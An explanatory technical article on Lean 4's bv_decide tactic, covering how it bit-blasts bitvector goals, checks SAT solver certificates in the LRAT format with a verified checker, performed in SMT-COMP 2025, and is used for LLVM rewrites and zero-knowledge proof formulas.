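# Lean's bv_decide tactic, checked SAT certificates and Leonardo de Moura's case for untrusted solvers

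## What bv_decide is for and where it came from

bv_decide is a command in Lean 4, a programming language in which users can also state and prove theorems. It handles statements about machine integers, the fixed-width numbers on which processors compute. The user writes a statement and puts the command after it. Lean then either accepts the statement as true for every possible input or shows an input for which it fails. Böving, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting*, the paper that describes the tool, name compiler backends, cryptographic algorithms and hardware designs as places where engineers need such proofs. An outside program does the searching. Lean does not trust that program: each time it reports success it must also supply a certificate, and Lean checks the certificate.

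The release post for Lean 4.12.0 (2024) contains an example of each outcome. The false statement is x < x + 1, for a 64-bit x. It holds for ordinary whole numbers, but bv_decide returns the one value for which it fails here, 2^64 − 1. This is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, so adding 1 wraps around to 0. The true statement is that (x AND (x − 1)) XOR x never has more than one bit set, where AND and XOR work bit by bit. Subtracting 1 flips the lowest 1 in x and every 0 below it, so the AND clears that 1, and the XOR with x then keeps only the bit that was cleared. For x = 1100, the three steps give 1011, 1000 and 0100. bv_decide proves the statement for all 2^64 inputs, about 18 quintillion, without checking each one.

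Böving and colleagues write that bv_decide "either solves a goal or provides a counter-example", but it can also time out. The external solver has ten seconds by default, according to Lean's documentation. If it needs longer, bv_decide produces neither a proof nor a counterexample unless the user raises the limit.

### The vocabulary

A *bitvector* is a fixed number of bits treated as one value. Arithmetic on n bits is arithmetic modulo 2^n. In four bits, for example, 1111 + 0001 = 0000 because there is no fifth bit to carry into. In a tutorial on bitvector solvers, Niemetz (2024) calls bitvectors the natural representation for machine integers and hardware registers.

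A *SAT solver* takes a formula whose variables can only be true or false. It finds values that make the formula true, or reports that none exist, in which case the formula is *unsatisfiable*. Solvers take their input in *clause form* (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables. For example, the formula with clauses (a OR b) and (NOT a OR b) is true when b is true, whatever the value of a. Adding a third clause, (NOT b), makes the formula unsatisfiable.

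An *SMT solver*, such as Z3 or Bitwuzla, accepts richer formulas, which may also contain integers, bitvectors and arrays, among other things. One of Niemetz's sample problems asks for a three-bit x below 4 such that 2x is not negative when read as a signed number and leaves remainder x + 1 when divided by 3. The solver can answer x = 1. Most SMT solvers use a SAT solver for bitvector problems, as Ozdemir, Niemetz and colleagues explain in *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019). They first rewrite the bitvector formula as a Boolean formula about its single bits, which is called *bit-blasting*. For instance, the lowest bit of x + 1 becomes "NOT the lowest bit of x".

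bv_decide bit-blasts too, so it covers roughly what an SMT solver does with bitvectors and leaves out the rest. When Hoang (2024), in *Relationship between Lean and SMT solvers*, asked on Lean's public chat how to connect Lean to a solver such as Z3, Kim Morrison replied that this was "research project level" and a very different question from the one bv_decide settles.

In Lean, a *tactic* is a command that builds all or part of a proof. bv_decide is a tactic, and so is the simpler `decide`, which proves 1 < 2^8 by working it out. The *kernel* is the small part of Lean that checks every proof, whichever tactic built it. It would reject a faulty tactic's proof of 256 < 2^8. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a proved statement to be true. For bv_decide, Lean's documentation puts the Lean compiler in the trusted base along with the kernel, because the tactic accepts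 the result of running compiled code. Lean's reference manual leaves the SAT solver out of the trusted base.

No trusted base can ensure that a theorem matches what its author meant. In the release post's own example, a function meant to count the set bits in a number moves two places at a time instead of one, so it checks only every second bit. For 3, which has two set bits, it returns 1. bv_decide proved a true theorem about that function, but the theorem is weaker than the sentence that introduces it. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, points out that someone must still compare the formal statement with the intended one in any proof assistant.

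### Why "no solution" needs a certificate

To prove a statement, bv_decide has the SAT solver look for an input that violates it. A violation is much easier to check than a claim that none exists, because a few lines of arithmetic can confirm it. For example, substituting 2^64 − 1 for x in x < x + 1 makes the right-hand side 0 in 64-bit arithmetic. This check works regardless of how the solver found the value or how many bugs the solver contains.

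If the solver reports that no violation exists, there is no assignment to substitute and check. A correct report looks the same as a mistaken one, and trying every assignment is infeasible, since 64 Boolean variables already have 2^64 of them. Yet a proof depends on this answer, and a solver bug could lead engineers to believe that a faulty chip or program is correct. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, by Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, gave this danger in 2017 as the reason for demanding a certificate.

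The certificates in use today are lists of extra clauses. The solver may add a clause only if doing so cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The last clause is the empty one, an OR of nothing, which no assignment makes true. If every added clause followed the rule, the original formula had no solution either. Such a list can be very long. Szeider passed 174 terabytes of certificates through Lean for a single geometry problem, checking them as the solver produced them because storing them was impractical.

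### How certificates came to carry hints

Early certificates spelled out every derivation in full. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues describe these "resolution proofs" as easy to check, but they take a modern solver a lot of work to write, and some techniques that solvers use did not fit into them. In the DRAT format, which dates from 2014, the solver writes down each clause as it learns it but leaves out the reasons, so the checker has to find them again. For each clause, the checker assumes the clause is false and follows the consequences through the formula until they contradict each other, which can take thousands of steps. Checking a DRAT certificate often takes several times as long as solving the problem, according to Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*. In 2017, the few DRAT checkers that came with a correctness proof were too slow for practical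 use.

LRAT, the format that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced that year, supplies the missing reasons as hints. Clauses are numbered, and each new clause comes with a list of the earlier clauses that justify it, in the order the checker should use them. Instead of searching, the checker follows the list and confirms that each step works, which makes it simple enough to prove correct. LRAT can also express every kind of step that solvers take, which GRIT, an earlier format with hints, could not.

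Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two such checkers, one in the theorem prover Coq and one in another prover, ACL2. They proved that whenever the Coq checker accepts a certificate, the formula is unsatisfiable, regardless of where the certificate came from. In their set-up, an unverified solver wrote a DRAT proof, then an unverified converter, DRAT-trim, checked it and added the hints to produce the certificate.

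That independence proved useful immediately. The converter approved 225 certificates from competition problems. The ACL2 checker confirmed 212 in just under 17 hours of processor time and rejected 11. It ran out of memory on one of the other two and crashed on the last. The researchers checked the smallest rejected files by hand, found them invalid, and concluded that the converter, at least, probably had bugs. The formulas may well have been unsatisfiable, but these files did not prove it.

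Proofs still had to go through a converter. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that a solver writing LRAT directly would lose much time and memory and might need complicated new code. Six years later, Pollitt and colleagues at the University of Freiburg found that the overhead was small. Pollitt added the feature to their solver CaDiCaL in about two months, as a master's project. On the unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition, writing LRAT slowed the solver by 5%. Writing and checking together added 30% to the solving time, against 180% for the DRAT route. For a problem that takes ten seconds to solve, the total is 13 seconds instead of 28, a noticeable difference to someone waiting at an editor.

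The 30% figure does not apply to Lean, because Pollitt and colleagues measured it with other checkers. Lean's checker is slower. On a 276-megabyte certificate, Szeider's import tool, which is built on the checker inside bv_decide, took about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker he compared it with.

### The people and the code

Leonardo de Moura, who argues that a prover can safely use fast but untrusted tools, wrote solvers before he wrote a prover. In an interview with Gigante (2026), *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, he recalls building an SMT solver named Yices at the research institute SRI. Microsoft hired him in 2006 to build another, which became Z3. The slides for his talk *From Z3 to Lean, Efficient Verification* (de Moura, 2017) list Nikolaj Bjørner and Christoph Wintersteiger as his collaborators on Z3. By 2017, Z3 had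 solved more than five billion constraints in the testing of Windows 8 and Office.

De Moura and Soonho Kong wrote the first code for Lean in the autumn of 2013. The 2017 slides present Lean as a bridge between automatic solvers and provers that a person steers, and they include an experiment that translated Lean goals into queries for Z3. De Moura later moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS). He and Sebastian Ullrich had rewritten Lean in Lean itself, and in August 2023 they launched the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), a non-profit that employs engineers to develop the system. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) lists his titles in March 2026 as Senior Principal Applied Scientist at AWS and Chief Architect of the Lean FRO.

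Leonardo de Moura did not write bv_decide. The 2025 paper lists eleven authors, with Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO first, and de Moura is not among them. Five of the others are at Cambridge, including Siddharth Bhat and Tobias Grosser. Abdalrhman Mohamed, Harun Khan and Clark Barrett are at Stanford, Joshua Clune is at Carnegie Mellon, and Léon Frenot is at ENS Lyon.

De Moura contributed to bv_decide's beginnings by mentoring Clune's internship at Amazon from June to September 2023. During it, Clune wrote a package for formulas in clause form and a fully verified LRAT checker, both in Lean. Meanwhile, the developers of a separate project, leanbv, had a working demonstration in which Lean's kernel replayed a certificate step by step. They suspected that this would not scale to the problems users care about, and speeding up the kernel would have taken a large effort. They instead recommended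 proof by reflection, which means proving a checker correct once and then running it, and they suggested using Clune's checker. bv_decide works this way and runs the checker as compiled code for speed, so its trusted base includes the compiler.

The developers built bv_decide in a package named LeanSAT. According to its readme, around May 2024 the package had a finished tactic for purely Boolean statements, `sat_decide`, and bv_decide was still in progress. The readme also listed reading certificates as a bottleneck, since the package could read only LRAT's text format. The compact binary format had become the default by the time the developers merged LeanSAT into Lean itself. The merge came with the nightly build of 29 August 2024, according to Lean's package index. Lean 4.12.0, released in October, included a copy of CaDiCaL, which LeanSAT users had previously had to install themselves.

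CaDiCaL still runs as a separate program. In *Invoking the SAT solver from a metaprogram*, Weber (2024) asked how to call it, and Böving explained that running it separately lets users substitute another solver and lets Lean stop the search whenever someone edits the file. Passing the formula through a file takes almost no time compared with the solving. Eric Wieser added in the same discussion that Lean keeps running if CaDiCaL crashes.

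## One theorem followed from machine integers to a checked certificate

The example in Lean's documentation for bv_decide is the theorem that (a AND b) + (a XOR b) = a OR b for all 64-bit values a and b. The number a AND b has a 1 where both inputs do, and a XOR b has a 1 where exactly one does, so the two never have a 1 in the same place. Adding them therefore never produces a carry, and the sum has a 1 wherever a or b does. For a = 1100 and b = 1010 in binary, the sum is 1000 + 0110 = 1110.

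The Lean proof has two commands. `intros` names a and b, and `bv_decide` then proves the theorem without any special reasoning about carries.

### From the statement to a data value

bv_decide first assumes the opposite of the goal, namely that the two sides differ for this a and b. It then has to derive a contradiction.

Next it simplifies the assumption with a fixed set of rewrite rules. According to Lean's documentation, the rules bring every assumption into the form "x = true", where x contains only operations on bitvectors and Booleans. They also apply simplifications from the solver Bitwuzla. Each rule is a theorem proved in Lean, and the kernel checks the rewritten result like any other proof. Sometimes simplification alone completes the proof, so the SAT solver never runs and there is no certificate.

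The remaining stages are ordinary compiled programs, which can't take apart a Lean proposition, so bv_decide represents the assumption as a data structure, a tree with "the two sides differ" at the top and two 64-bit variables at the bottom. It also builds a proof that the tree, evaluated at the actual a and b, has the same value as the original expression. It assembles this proof from small theorems in the file *Std.Tactic.BVDecide.Reflect*, one for each operation. For addition, the theorem is that if two trees match their terms, the sum of the trees matches the sum of the terms. Nobody has to trust the code that builds the tree, because the kernel would reject the proof if the tree were wrong.

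bv_decide then uses proof by reflection. The program that the developers proved correct takes such a tree and a certificate, and if it returns "true", no values of the variables make the tree true. The proof of a new theorem stays short however long the certificate is. Szeider points out that replaying the certificate in the kernel instead gives a proof that grows with the certificate.

According to Lean's documentation, the tree language's only operations on two bitvectors are AND, OR, XOR, addition, multiplication, and unsigned division and remainder. The simplification rules have to express everything else in terms of what the language provides. For example, they can turn subtraction into addition, since x − y equals x + (NOT y) + 1. If no rule can reduce a new operation this way, Lean's instructions require the developer to add a circuit for it and prove the circuit correct.

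### From the data value to clauses

The program first bit-blasts the tree into an *and-inverter graph*, a circuit made only of two-input AND gates and negations. Lean's *Std.Sat.AIG.Basic* stores each negation as a single extra bit on a gate's input, so negations add no gates. Other operations combine ANDs and negations, sometimes using several gates. For single bits, a OR b is NOT (NOT a AND NOT b), and a XOR b is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b).

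The example theorem contains a AND b, a OR b and a XOR b. Built separately, the AND and the OR each need one gate per bit, and the XOR needs three. But the XOR can reuse the other two, which reduces the total from five gates per bit to three. bv_decide finds such repeats with a cache of the parts it has already built. Lean's *Std.Sat.AIG.Cached* implements this cache.

Addition works as it does on paper, from the lowest position up. Each bit of the sum is the XOR of the two input bits and the incoming carry. The outgoing carry is 1 when at least two of those three bits are 1. The circuit drops the carry out of the highest position.

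The developers collected these circuits from other solvers, including Bitwuzla and Z3, and proved them correct in Lean. The slides *Mechanized Finite Domain Solvers* illustrate such a proof with the sum 011 + 100. A circuit gets 111 by combining bits, while Lean's definition of addition converts the inputs to the natural numbers 3 and 4, adds them to get 7, and converts that back to 111. The developers had to prove that the two methods agree at every width, because the same code builds the adder for 8 bits and for 64. The resulting theorem, `unsat_of_bitblast`, is that if no input makes the circuit output 1, then no values make the tree true. It is in Lean's *Std.Tactic.BVDecide.Bitblast.BVExpr.Circuit.Lemmas*.

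bv_decide must then convert the circuit into a list of clauses. Multiplying it out could produce an enormous formula, so bv_decide uses the Tseitin transformation, which gives each gate its own variable and adds three clauses that force the variable to equal the gate's output. This stage also has a proof, the theorem `toCNF_equisat` in Lean's *Std.Sat.AIG.CNF*, which establishes that the clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when the circuit can never output 1.

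### The one-bit case by hand

With 64-bit inputs the clause list is too long to read, but one bit is enough to show how a certificate works. In one bit, 1 + 1 wraps around to 0, so addition is the same as XOR. Let p = a AND b, q = a XOR b, s = p XOR q and o = a OR b. Here s is the left-hand side of the theorem and o the right-hand side, and the negated goal is that s differs from o. Writing ¬ for NOT, this gives 16 clauses:

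| Relation | Clauses |
| --- | --- |
| p = a AND b | 1: ¬p OR a; 2: ¬p OR b; 3: p OR ¬a OR ¬b |
| q = a XOR b | 4: ¬q OR a OR b; 5: ¬q OR ¬a OR ¬b; 6: q OR ¬a OR b; 7: q OR a OR ¬b |
| s = p XOR q | 8: ¬s OR p OR q; 9: ¬s OR ¬p OR ¬q; 10: s OR ¬p OR q; 11: s OR p OR ¬q |
| o = a OR b | 12: o OR ¬a; 13: o OR ¬b; 14: ¬o OR a OR b |
| s differs from o | 15: s OR o; 16: ¬s OR ¬o |

bv_decide itself would produce other clauses, because it simplifies first and then translates AND gates only, whereas this list translates XOR and OR directly.

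Four new clauses refute the list: (a OR b), (a), (b) and the empty clause, in that order. For each, the checker assumes the clause is false and goes through the hinted clauses. In every hinted clause except the last, all literals (variables or their negations) must be false except one that has no value yet, and the checker then sets that one to true. In the last, every literal must be false, which is a contradiction.

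| New clause | Assumption | Forced values, each after the number of the clause that forces it | Clause with every literal false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17: a OR b | a = 0, b = 0 | 1: p = 0; 4: q = 0; 14: o = 0; 15: s = 1 | 8 |
| 18: a | a = 0 | 17: b = 1; 1: p = 0; 7: q = 1; 13: o = 1; 16: s = 0 | 11 |
| 19: b | b = 0 | 18: a = 1; 2: p = 0; 6: q = 1; 12: o = 1; 16: s = 0 | 11 |
| 20: empty | none | 18: a = 1; 19: b = 1; 3: p = 1; 5: q = 0; 12: o = 1; 16: s = 0 | 10 |

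In the first row, the checker assumes that a and b are both 0. Clause 1 is (¬p OR a), so p must be 0. Clauses 4 and 14 make q and o 0 as well. Clause 15 requires s or o to be true, so s must be 1. That makes all three parts of clause 8, (¬s OR p OR q), false. Because of this contradiction, (a OR b) must hold, and the checker adds it to the list as clause 17. Later steps can use clause 17, and the check of clause 18 does. In the last row, the checker assumes nothing, so the contradiction comes from the clauses alone, and they have no solution.

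In an LRAT file, variables are numbers. If a is 1 and b is 2, the first step is the line `17 1 2 0 1 4 14 15 8 0`. It contains the new clause's number, the clause itself, a zero, the hints in the order they are used, and a closing zero. The order matters because, in the checking algorithm of Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, a hint fails if its clause still has two or more open literals. If clause 8 were the first hint, its three variables would all be open and the checker would reject the line. A certificate can also delete clauses to save memory. This one could delete clause 17 once clause 18 is in place, since no later step refers to it.

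Every clause in this refutation follows from the ones before it. LRAT also allows a stronger rule called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology), which can safely add a clause that does not follow. One literal in the new clause is its pivot. For every existing clause that contains the pivot's negation, the checker combines the rest of that clause with the new clause and confirms, by the method above, that the combined clause follows from the existing ones. If a solution to the existing clauses violates the new one, making the pivot true satisfies the new clause and keeps all the others satisfied.

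### From the solver's answer to a theorem

In the real run, CaDiCaL has to find the refutation. By default, `bv_decide` looks for a copy of the solver next to Lean's program and then elsewhere on the machine. This stage has no correctness proof and does not need one, because everything the solver writes goes to the checker.

The same is true of the next stage, trimming. Solvers learn many clauses that the proof doesn't need. In the one-bit case, a solver might have learned (¬p OR ¬q), which means that p and q are never both true. The clause is correct, but none of the four steps uses it. By default, Lean removes such clauses with an algorithm from Pollitt and colleagues, which keeps only what the empty clause depends on. If trimming removed a needed clause, the check would fail and there would be no theorem.

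Then the checker runs as compiled code. It bit-blasts the tree again and checks the certificate against the resulting clauses, rather than those in the file that CaDiCaL read. So if Lean had written that file incorrectly, CaDiCaL would have refuted the wrong formula, but its certificate could not produce a false theorem.

The theorem `check_sound`, in Lean's *Std.Tactic.BVDecide.LRAT.Checker*, guarantees that for every formula in clause form and every certificate, if `check` returns true, the formula is unsatisfiable. Szeider describes how the proof uses a separate result for each kind of step. Adding a clause that follows from the formula leaves the set of solutions unchanged. A RAT step may remove some solutions but never all of them, and a deletion can only add solutions.

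Lean now works backward from the successful check to the theorem. Because the check succeeded, the clauses are unsatisfiable. By `toCNF_equisat` the circuit can never output 1, and by `unsat_of_bitblast` no values make the tree true. But the proof began by assuming that the two sides differ, which would make the tree true. This contradiction proves the theorem about a and b. The kernel checks this chain of reasoning but doesn't rerun the checker, and relies on Lean's compiled code for that result. A debugging option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, turns off the certificate check altogether, which leaves the user trusting the solver.

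### When the solver finds an assignment

Suppose the user had mistakenly written XOR on the right-hand side, so that the claim was (a AND b) + (a XOR b) = a XOR b. The clauses would then have a solution. For one-bit integers, the solution is a = 1 and b = 1, which makes the left side 1 and the right side 0. The solver returns a true or false value for every variable, including the ones that stand for gates. bv_decide takes the values for the bits of a and b, assembles them into two numbers and shows these to the user.

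bv_decide can return a *spurious* counterexample, one that relies on a value the real term never takes. This happens because it treats a term with a definition it does not support as a variable that could have any value. For example, a user might define double(x) as x + x. bv_decide can still prove that double(x) XOR double(x) = 0, since this holds for any value of double(x). A proof found this way is always valid, because what holds for every value holds for the actual one. But bv_decide fails to prove that double(x) is even, because the solver can assign 1 to double(x). The user can remove this counterexample by unfolding the definition before calling bv_decide.

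A second cause is an assumption that the tool could not translate. A user might assume that x is a prime greater than 2 and ask bv_decide to prove that x is odd. The tool cannot translate the assumption that x is prime, so it may return x = 4 as a counterexample. Lean's documentation describes a diagnosis that checks counterexamples for both causes, unknown symbols and left-out assumptions.

### Storing the certificate

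A solver run can take seconds, and a large project would repeat it whenever someone rebuilds the proofs. If the user writes `bv_decide?` instead of `bv_decide`, Lean runs the solver once, saves the certificate and offers to replace the command with `bv_check` and the name of the saved file. By default, Lean forms that name from the Lean file, the theorem, and the line and column of the command.

From then on, `bv_check` reads the certificate from disk, so people can verify the theorem without installing a SAT solver. It still simplifies the goal, builds the clauses and runs the checker, so the theorem is as secure as before. The certificate is an extra file to keep, and if someone edits the theorem, the clauses change and the old certificate will usually fail. `check_sound` guarantees that an outdated certificate cannot make a false statement pass.

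### Limits

bv_decide's most basic limit is that every width must be a specific number. It can prove the example for 64 bits, and separately for 32 or 8, but not for all widths, because a circuit must have a fixed number of wires. Work in the programme of SPLASH (2025), a programming-languages conference, addresses this gap by treating a statement as a machine that reads the inputs one bit at a time, starting from the lowest. For x AND x = x, the machine outputs 1 at each position where the two sides agree. If it can only output 1, the statement holds at every width.

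Multiplication is the other difficulty. According to Lean's library documentation, the circuit for x · y adds up shifted copies of x, one for each bit of y that is 1. Since the circuit has to allow for every y, a 64-bit product takes 63 additions, while the example theorem has only one. *Mechanized Finite Domain Solvers* reports this problem with a library that expresses floating-point arithmetic in a form bv_decide can handle. Multiplication and division there time out at widths above 10, sometimes in bv_decide and sometimes earlier, in simplification, and the paper calls division "brutal".

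Two options can help by avoiding the circuit. `acNf` puts sums and products into a standard order, so that x · (y · z) and (z · y) · x become the same term before bit-blasting. `shortCircuit` is for goals that do not depend on what the multiplications compute, such as proving x · y = u · v from x = u and y = v.

### What it accepts today

Most of the tool's growth since 2024 has been in translating other kinds of data into bitvectors. Lean's ordinary machine integer types came first, in March 2025, when Lean 4.17.0 added a step that turns them into bitvectors of the same size. In April, Lean 4.18.0 added basic support for enumerations, which are types with a fixed list of named values. For example, a type with the values red, green and blue fits into two bits, and the tool can then reason about whether two colours are equal.

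By October 2025, bv_decide also supported structures, which group several values into a record. That month, Böving and colleagues described how it translates both kinds of type. It splits a record into its fields and handles each separately. Lean 4.33.0, released in August 2026, restricted how bv_decide handles equality between whole records. It now uses only theorems that reduce such an equality to equality of the fields, so users may have to ask Lean to generate such a theorem or write it themselves.

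In February 2026, Lean 4.28.0 added `solverMode`, which lets users tune the solver to find either proofs or counterexamples. Two larger extensions appear in Lean's current list of options, *Std.Tactic.BVDecide.Syntax*, but not in a Lean list that predates `solverMode`.

The first of these, `uf`, supports *uninterpreted functions*, which are constrained only by the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs. It works by repeated refinement. To prove that x = y implies f(x) = f(y), the tool can begin by treating f(x) and f(y) as two unrelated variables. The solver then finds an assignment where x and y are equal but the outputs differ. This breaks the rule, so the tool adds the missing constraint and tries again, up to a limit the user can set. This removes some spurious counterexamples, but not the one for double(x), because ruling that one out depends on what the function computes.

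The second, `epr`, covers *effectively propositional* logic, a fragment with "for all" statements in which any false claim has a counterexample with a limited number of objects. One claim in this fragment is that if a relation "before" is transitive and never holds between an object and itself, then x before y, y before z and z before x cannot all be true. Any counterexample, even one with thousands of objects, could be reduced to x, y and z, because the two rules still hold when the other objects are removed. Two bits are enough to number three objects, so this becomes a question about bitvectors. bv_decide treats the relation itself as an unknown function, so the user also has to turn on `uf` for such problems.

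## What it has solved: a solver competition, LLVM and Amazon

Böving, Bhat and colleagues (2025) entered bv_decide in SMT-COMP, the yearly competition for SMT solvers, and archived the entry as *bv_decide SMT-COMP 2025 Submission*. It competed in the division for bitvector problems without "for all" or "there exists". In the single-query track, a solver has 1,200 seconds to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. For someone using the tactic, an "unsatisfiable" result proves the theorem, while a "satisfiable" result gives a counterexample.

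According to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), bv_decide solved 8,638 of the 10,703 problems (81%), while the winner, Bitwuzla-MachBV, solved 98%. No solver in the division gave a wrong answer, so the results offer some evidence of how much checking reduces performance, but none of how often it is needed.

| Solver | Solved in 1,200 s | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Solved in 24 s |
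| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitwuzla-MachBV | 10,523 | 4,929 | 5,594 | 10,101 |
| Bitwuzla | 10,498 | 4,931 | 5,567 | 10,019 |
| cvc5 | 9,938 | 4,790 | 5,148 | 8,498 |
| Z3-alpha-base | 8,945 | 4,467 | 4,478 | 7,351 |
| bv_decide-nokernel | 8,862 | 4,713 | 4,149 | 6,049 |
| bv_decide | 8,638 | 4,627 | 4,011 | 5,694 |

Z3-alpha-base is one of three baselines for entries built on Z3. These baselines solved between 8,541 and 8,945 problems, so bv_decide came close to Z3 overall. bv_decide solved more satisfiable problems than any of the Z3 variants, but it was weaker at proving problems unsatisfiable. It solved 93% of the satisfiable problems and 71% of the unsatisfiable ones, while the winner solved 99% of each.

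### The price of checking

The developers also entered a variant named bv_decide-nokernel, which, judging by its name, probably uses the debugging option that skips the certificate check. The difference between the two entries' results gives a rough measure of how much checking slows bv_decide.

The gap between the two entries must include some other work besides certificate checking, probably in Lean's kernel. The variant solved 86 more satisfiable problems than the full tool, even though a satisfiable answer has no certificate. SMT-LIB, the public library of solver benchmarks, lists times of 810 seconds for bv_decide and 147 for the variant on one of these problems. Bitwuzla needed less than one second.

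bv_decide used about 638,000 seconds of processor time on the problems it solved, and the variant used 426,000 on those it solved. bv_decide therefore averaged 74 seconds per solved problem, about 50% more than the variant's 48. For unsatisfiable problems alone, the averages were 87 and 52 seconds. The comparison is approximate because the two entries solved different sets of problems. The variant's total includes the extra problems it solved, which were probably hard, so the ratio is likely somewhat higher on the problems both solved.

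Checking has a much smaller effect on the number of problems solved. The winner solved 1,885 more problems than bv_decide, and the variant recovered only 224 of them, so most of the gap must come from the earlier stages: simplification, bit-blasting and the SAT solver's search. A faster checker would give people answers sooner, but bv_decide would still solve far fewer problems than Bitwuzla.

The 24-second scores are closer to what someone working in an editor experiences. Within that time bv_decide solved 5,694 problems, just over half of the total, and the winner solved 10,101. In the full 20 minutes, bv_decide solved almost 3,000 more and the winner 422 more. Raising the time limit is therefore often worthwhile with bv_decide, which by default allows the SAT solver ten seconds.

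Bitwuzla and Z3 have no correctness proof, so a fairer comparison for bv_decide is CoqQFBV, a bit-blaster that its developers proved correct in Coq. GL, one of the earlier verified bit-blasters, turns finite statements in the prover ACL2 into SAT problems, but its developers did not design it for SMT-LIB, and it lacks some of the standard operations, such as division. CoqQFBV supports all of them. Böving and colleagues ran bv_decide on the full set of SMT-LIB bitvector problems and report that it solved more than CoqQFBV, which they describe as the previous state of the art in verified bit-blasting.

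### Compiler rewrites in LLVM

LLVM is a collection of compiler components shared by many programming languages, including Rust and Swift. It replaces some expressions with equivalent ones that take less computation. The theorem from the previous section could justify replacing (a AND b) + (a XOR b), which takes three operations, with a OR b, which takes one. If a replacement is wrong for even one input, the compiler can silently break a correct program.

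Böving and colleagues used bv_decide to verify more than 7,000 statements extracted from LLVM. To their knowledge, this is the largest verification of LLVM rewrites in a theorem prover. Rewrites suit the tool well because most are short statements about a few machine integers, and a compiler contains too many to prove by hand. But each proof covers a rewrite for only one bit width.

A later project applies the tool to *instruction selection*, the stage in which a compiler chooses machine instructions for each operation. For example, the basic instruction set of RISC-V, an open processor design, has no NOT instruction. A compiler can instead use XOR with a constant whose bits are all 1, and the theorem to prove is that this XOR gives the same result as NOT for every 64-bit input.

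The programme of a 2026 LLVM conference describes an instruction selector for RISC-V that its developers verified in Lean. They took the meaning of each instruction from an automatic Lean translation of the official RISC-V specification, then verified instruction choices and optimisations that LLVM uses. In their slides, Cicolini and Kuhn (2026) name bv_decide as the proof tool and give Lean's double role as programming language and prover as a reason for choosing it. Luisa Cicolini is also one of the developers who wrote the 2025 bv_decide paper.

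The usual alternative is a compiler such as CompCert, whose developers verified its whole backend with long proofs written by hand. The Lean project automates much of that work, but the resulting code is somewhat slower. By an estimate from LLVM's analysis tool, code from the verified selector takes 11.9% more processor cycles than code from GlobalISel, one of LLVM's standard selectors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

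A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that secret data has a certain property without revealing the data. Cryptocurrencies and some voting systems use such proofs. The cryptography does arithmetic modulo a large prime, in a *finite field*, but the programs being proved about use machine integers, so engineers have to rewrite bit operations as field arithmetic. For example, if x and y are single bits, x OR y becomes x + y − x·y, which is 0 when both bits are 0 and 1 otherwise. An error in such a formula could let someone prove a false claim.

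*Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (Pertseva, Robert and colleagues, 2026) presents BitModEq, a tactic that checks these formulas and uses bv_decide for its final step. The four researchers work at Stanford and the company Galois. One of them, Clark Barrett, also helped write the bv_decide paper, so the group is not entirely independent of the tool's developers.

SMT solvers have trouble with such problems. They cannot convert field elements to bitvectors directly, so the user has to introduce a separate variable for every bit. They also lack "less than" for field elements, so to say that e fits in two bits, the user has to write e·(e − 1)·(e − 2)·(e − 3) = 0. For 32 bits, the same method needs more than four billion factors.

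BitModEq converts the field elements to ordinary whole numbers and then to bitvectors. The subtraction in x + y − x·y makes this harder, because a negative result would wrap around to a number just below the prime. The tactic checks the four possible pairs of values for x and y and finds that x·y is never larger than x + y, so it can treat the subtraction as ordinary. Without such a bound, it would have to keep the reduction modulo the prime, and the bitvectors would be much wider and slower to bit-blast. Once only bitvectors remain, bv_decide proves that the two sides are equal.

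For the OR formula, BitModEq managed inputs of up to 32 bits within five minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. The SMT solver cvc5 reached three bits under the same limits, or nine if it was allowed to assume that values never overflow. Pertseva and colleagues then tested formulas from two real systems:

| Source of the formulas | Problems | BitModEq | cvc5, assuming no overflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
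| Jolt, tables with 8-bit inputs | 24 | 24 | 21 |
| Jolt, tables with 32-bit inputs | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| CirC | 1,318 | 737 | 621 |

Jolt proves that a processor ran a program correctly, and CirC is a compiler for zero-knowledge proofs. BitModEq had the harder task in every row because it also proved that values stay in range. When cvc5 had to prove this too for Jolt, it solved four of the smaller problems and none of the larger ones. On CirC, cvc5 did better at widths up to six bits, and BitModEq did better at every tested width of eight bits or more. BitModEq is weaker on formulas that depend on division in the field, which bitvectors do not capture well. BitModEq's developers estimate that 42% of the CirC problems involve some behaviour specific to fields.

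bv_decide deserves only part of the credit. When Pertseva and colleagues replaced their own method for finding bounds with Lean's existing tactics, the number of solved CirC problems fell from 737 to 434, and the number for the smaller Jolt tables fell from 24 to 7. On the Jolt problems that BitModEq solved, finding bounds took 52% of the running time and bv_decide 21%. The tool works here as a component that other proof automation can call once it has put a problem into the right form.

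The project also found a bug in CirC's code for 32-bit arithmetic right shifts. The bug did not occur at smaller widths, so tests on small integers would have missed it. The researchers found it with an SMT solver they ran for comparison, not with bv_decide. CirC's developers have fixed it.

Pertseva and colleagues describe BitModEq's proofs as checked by Lean's kernel, but the proofs also rely on Lean's compiler because their last step uses bv_decide.

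### The certificate checker on larger problems

bv_decide's checker is also useful without the rest of the tool. Szeider's import program, lrat-catcher, applies it to certificates from any SAT solver. The problems come from combinatorics, and their certificates are far larger than those a person would wait for in an editor.

Szeider's measurements support running a verified checker instead of replaying each step in the kernel. The `lrat_proof` command in Lean's mathematics library, which replays certificates, ran out of memory on a 63-megabyte certificate proving that ten pigeons do not fit into nine holes with one pigeon per hole. His program imported the same certificate in 16 seconds.

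The compiled checker also needs a lot of memory if it loads the whole certificate at once. Szeider found that it takes about 16 gigabytes of memory for each gigabyte of certificate. His program avoids this by checking the certificate one piece at a time. He proved, without changing Lean's checker, that a refutation assembled from these pieces is still valid.

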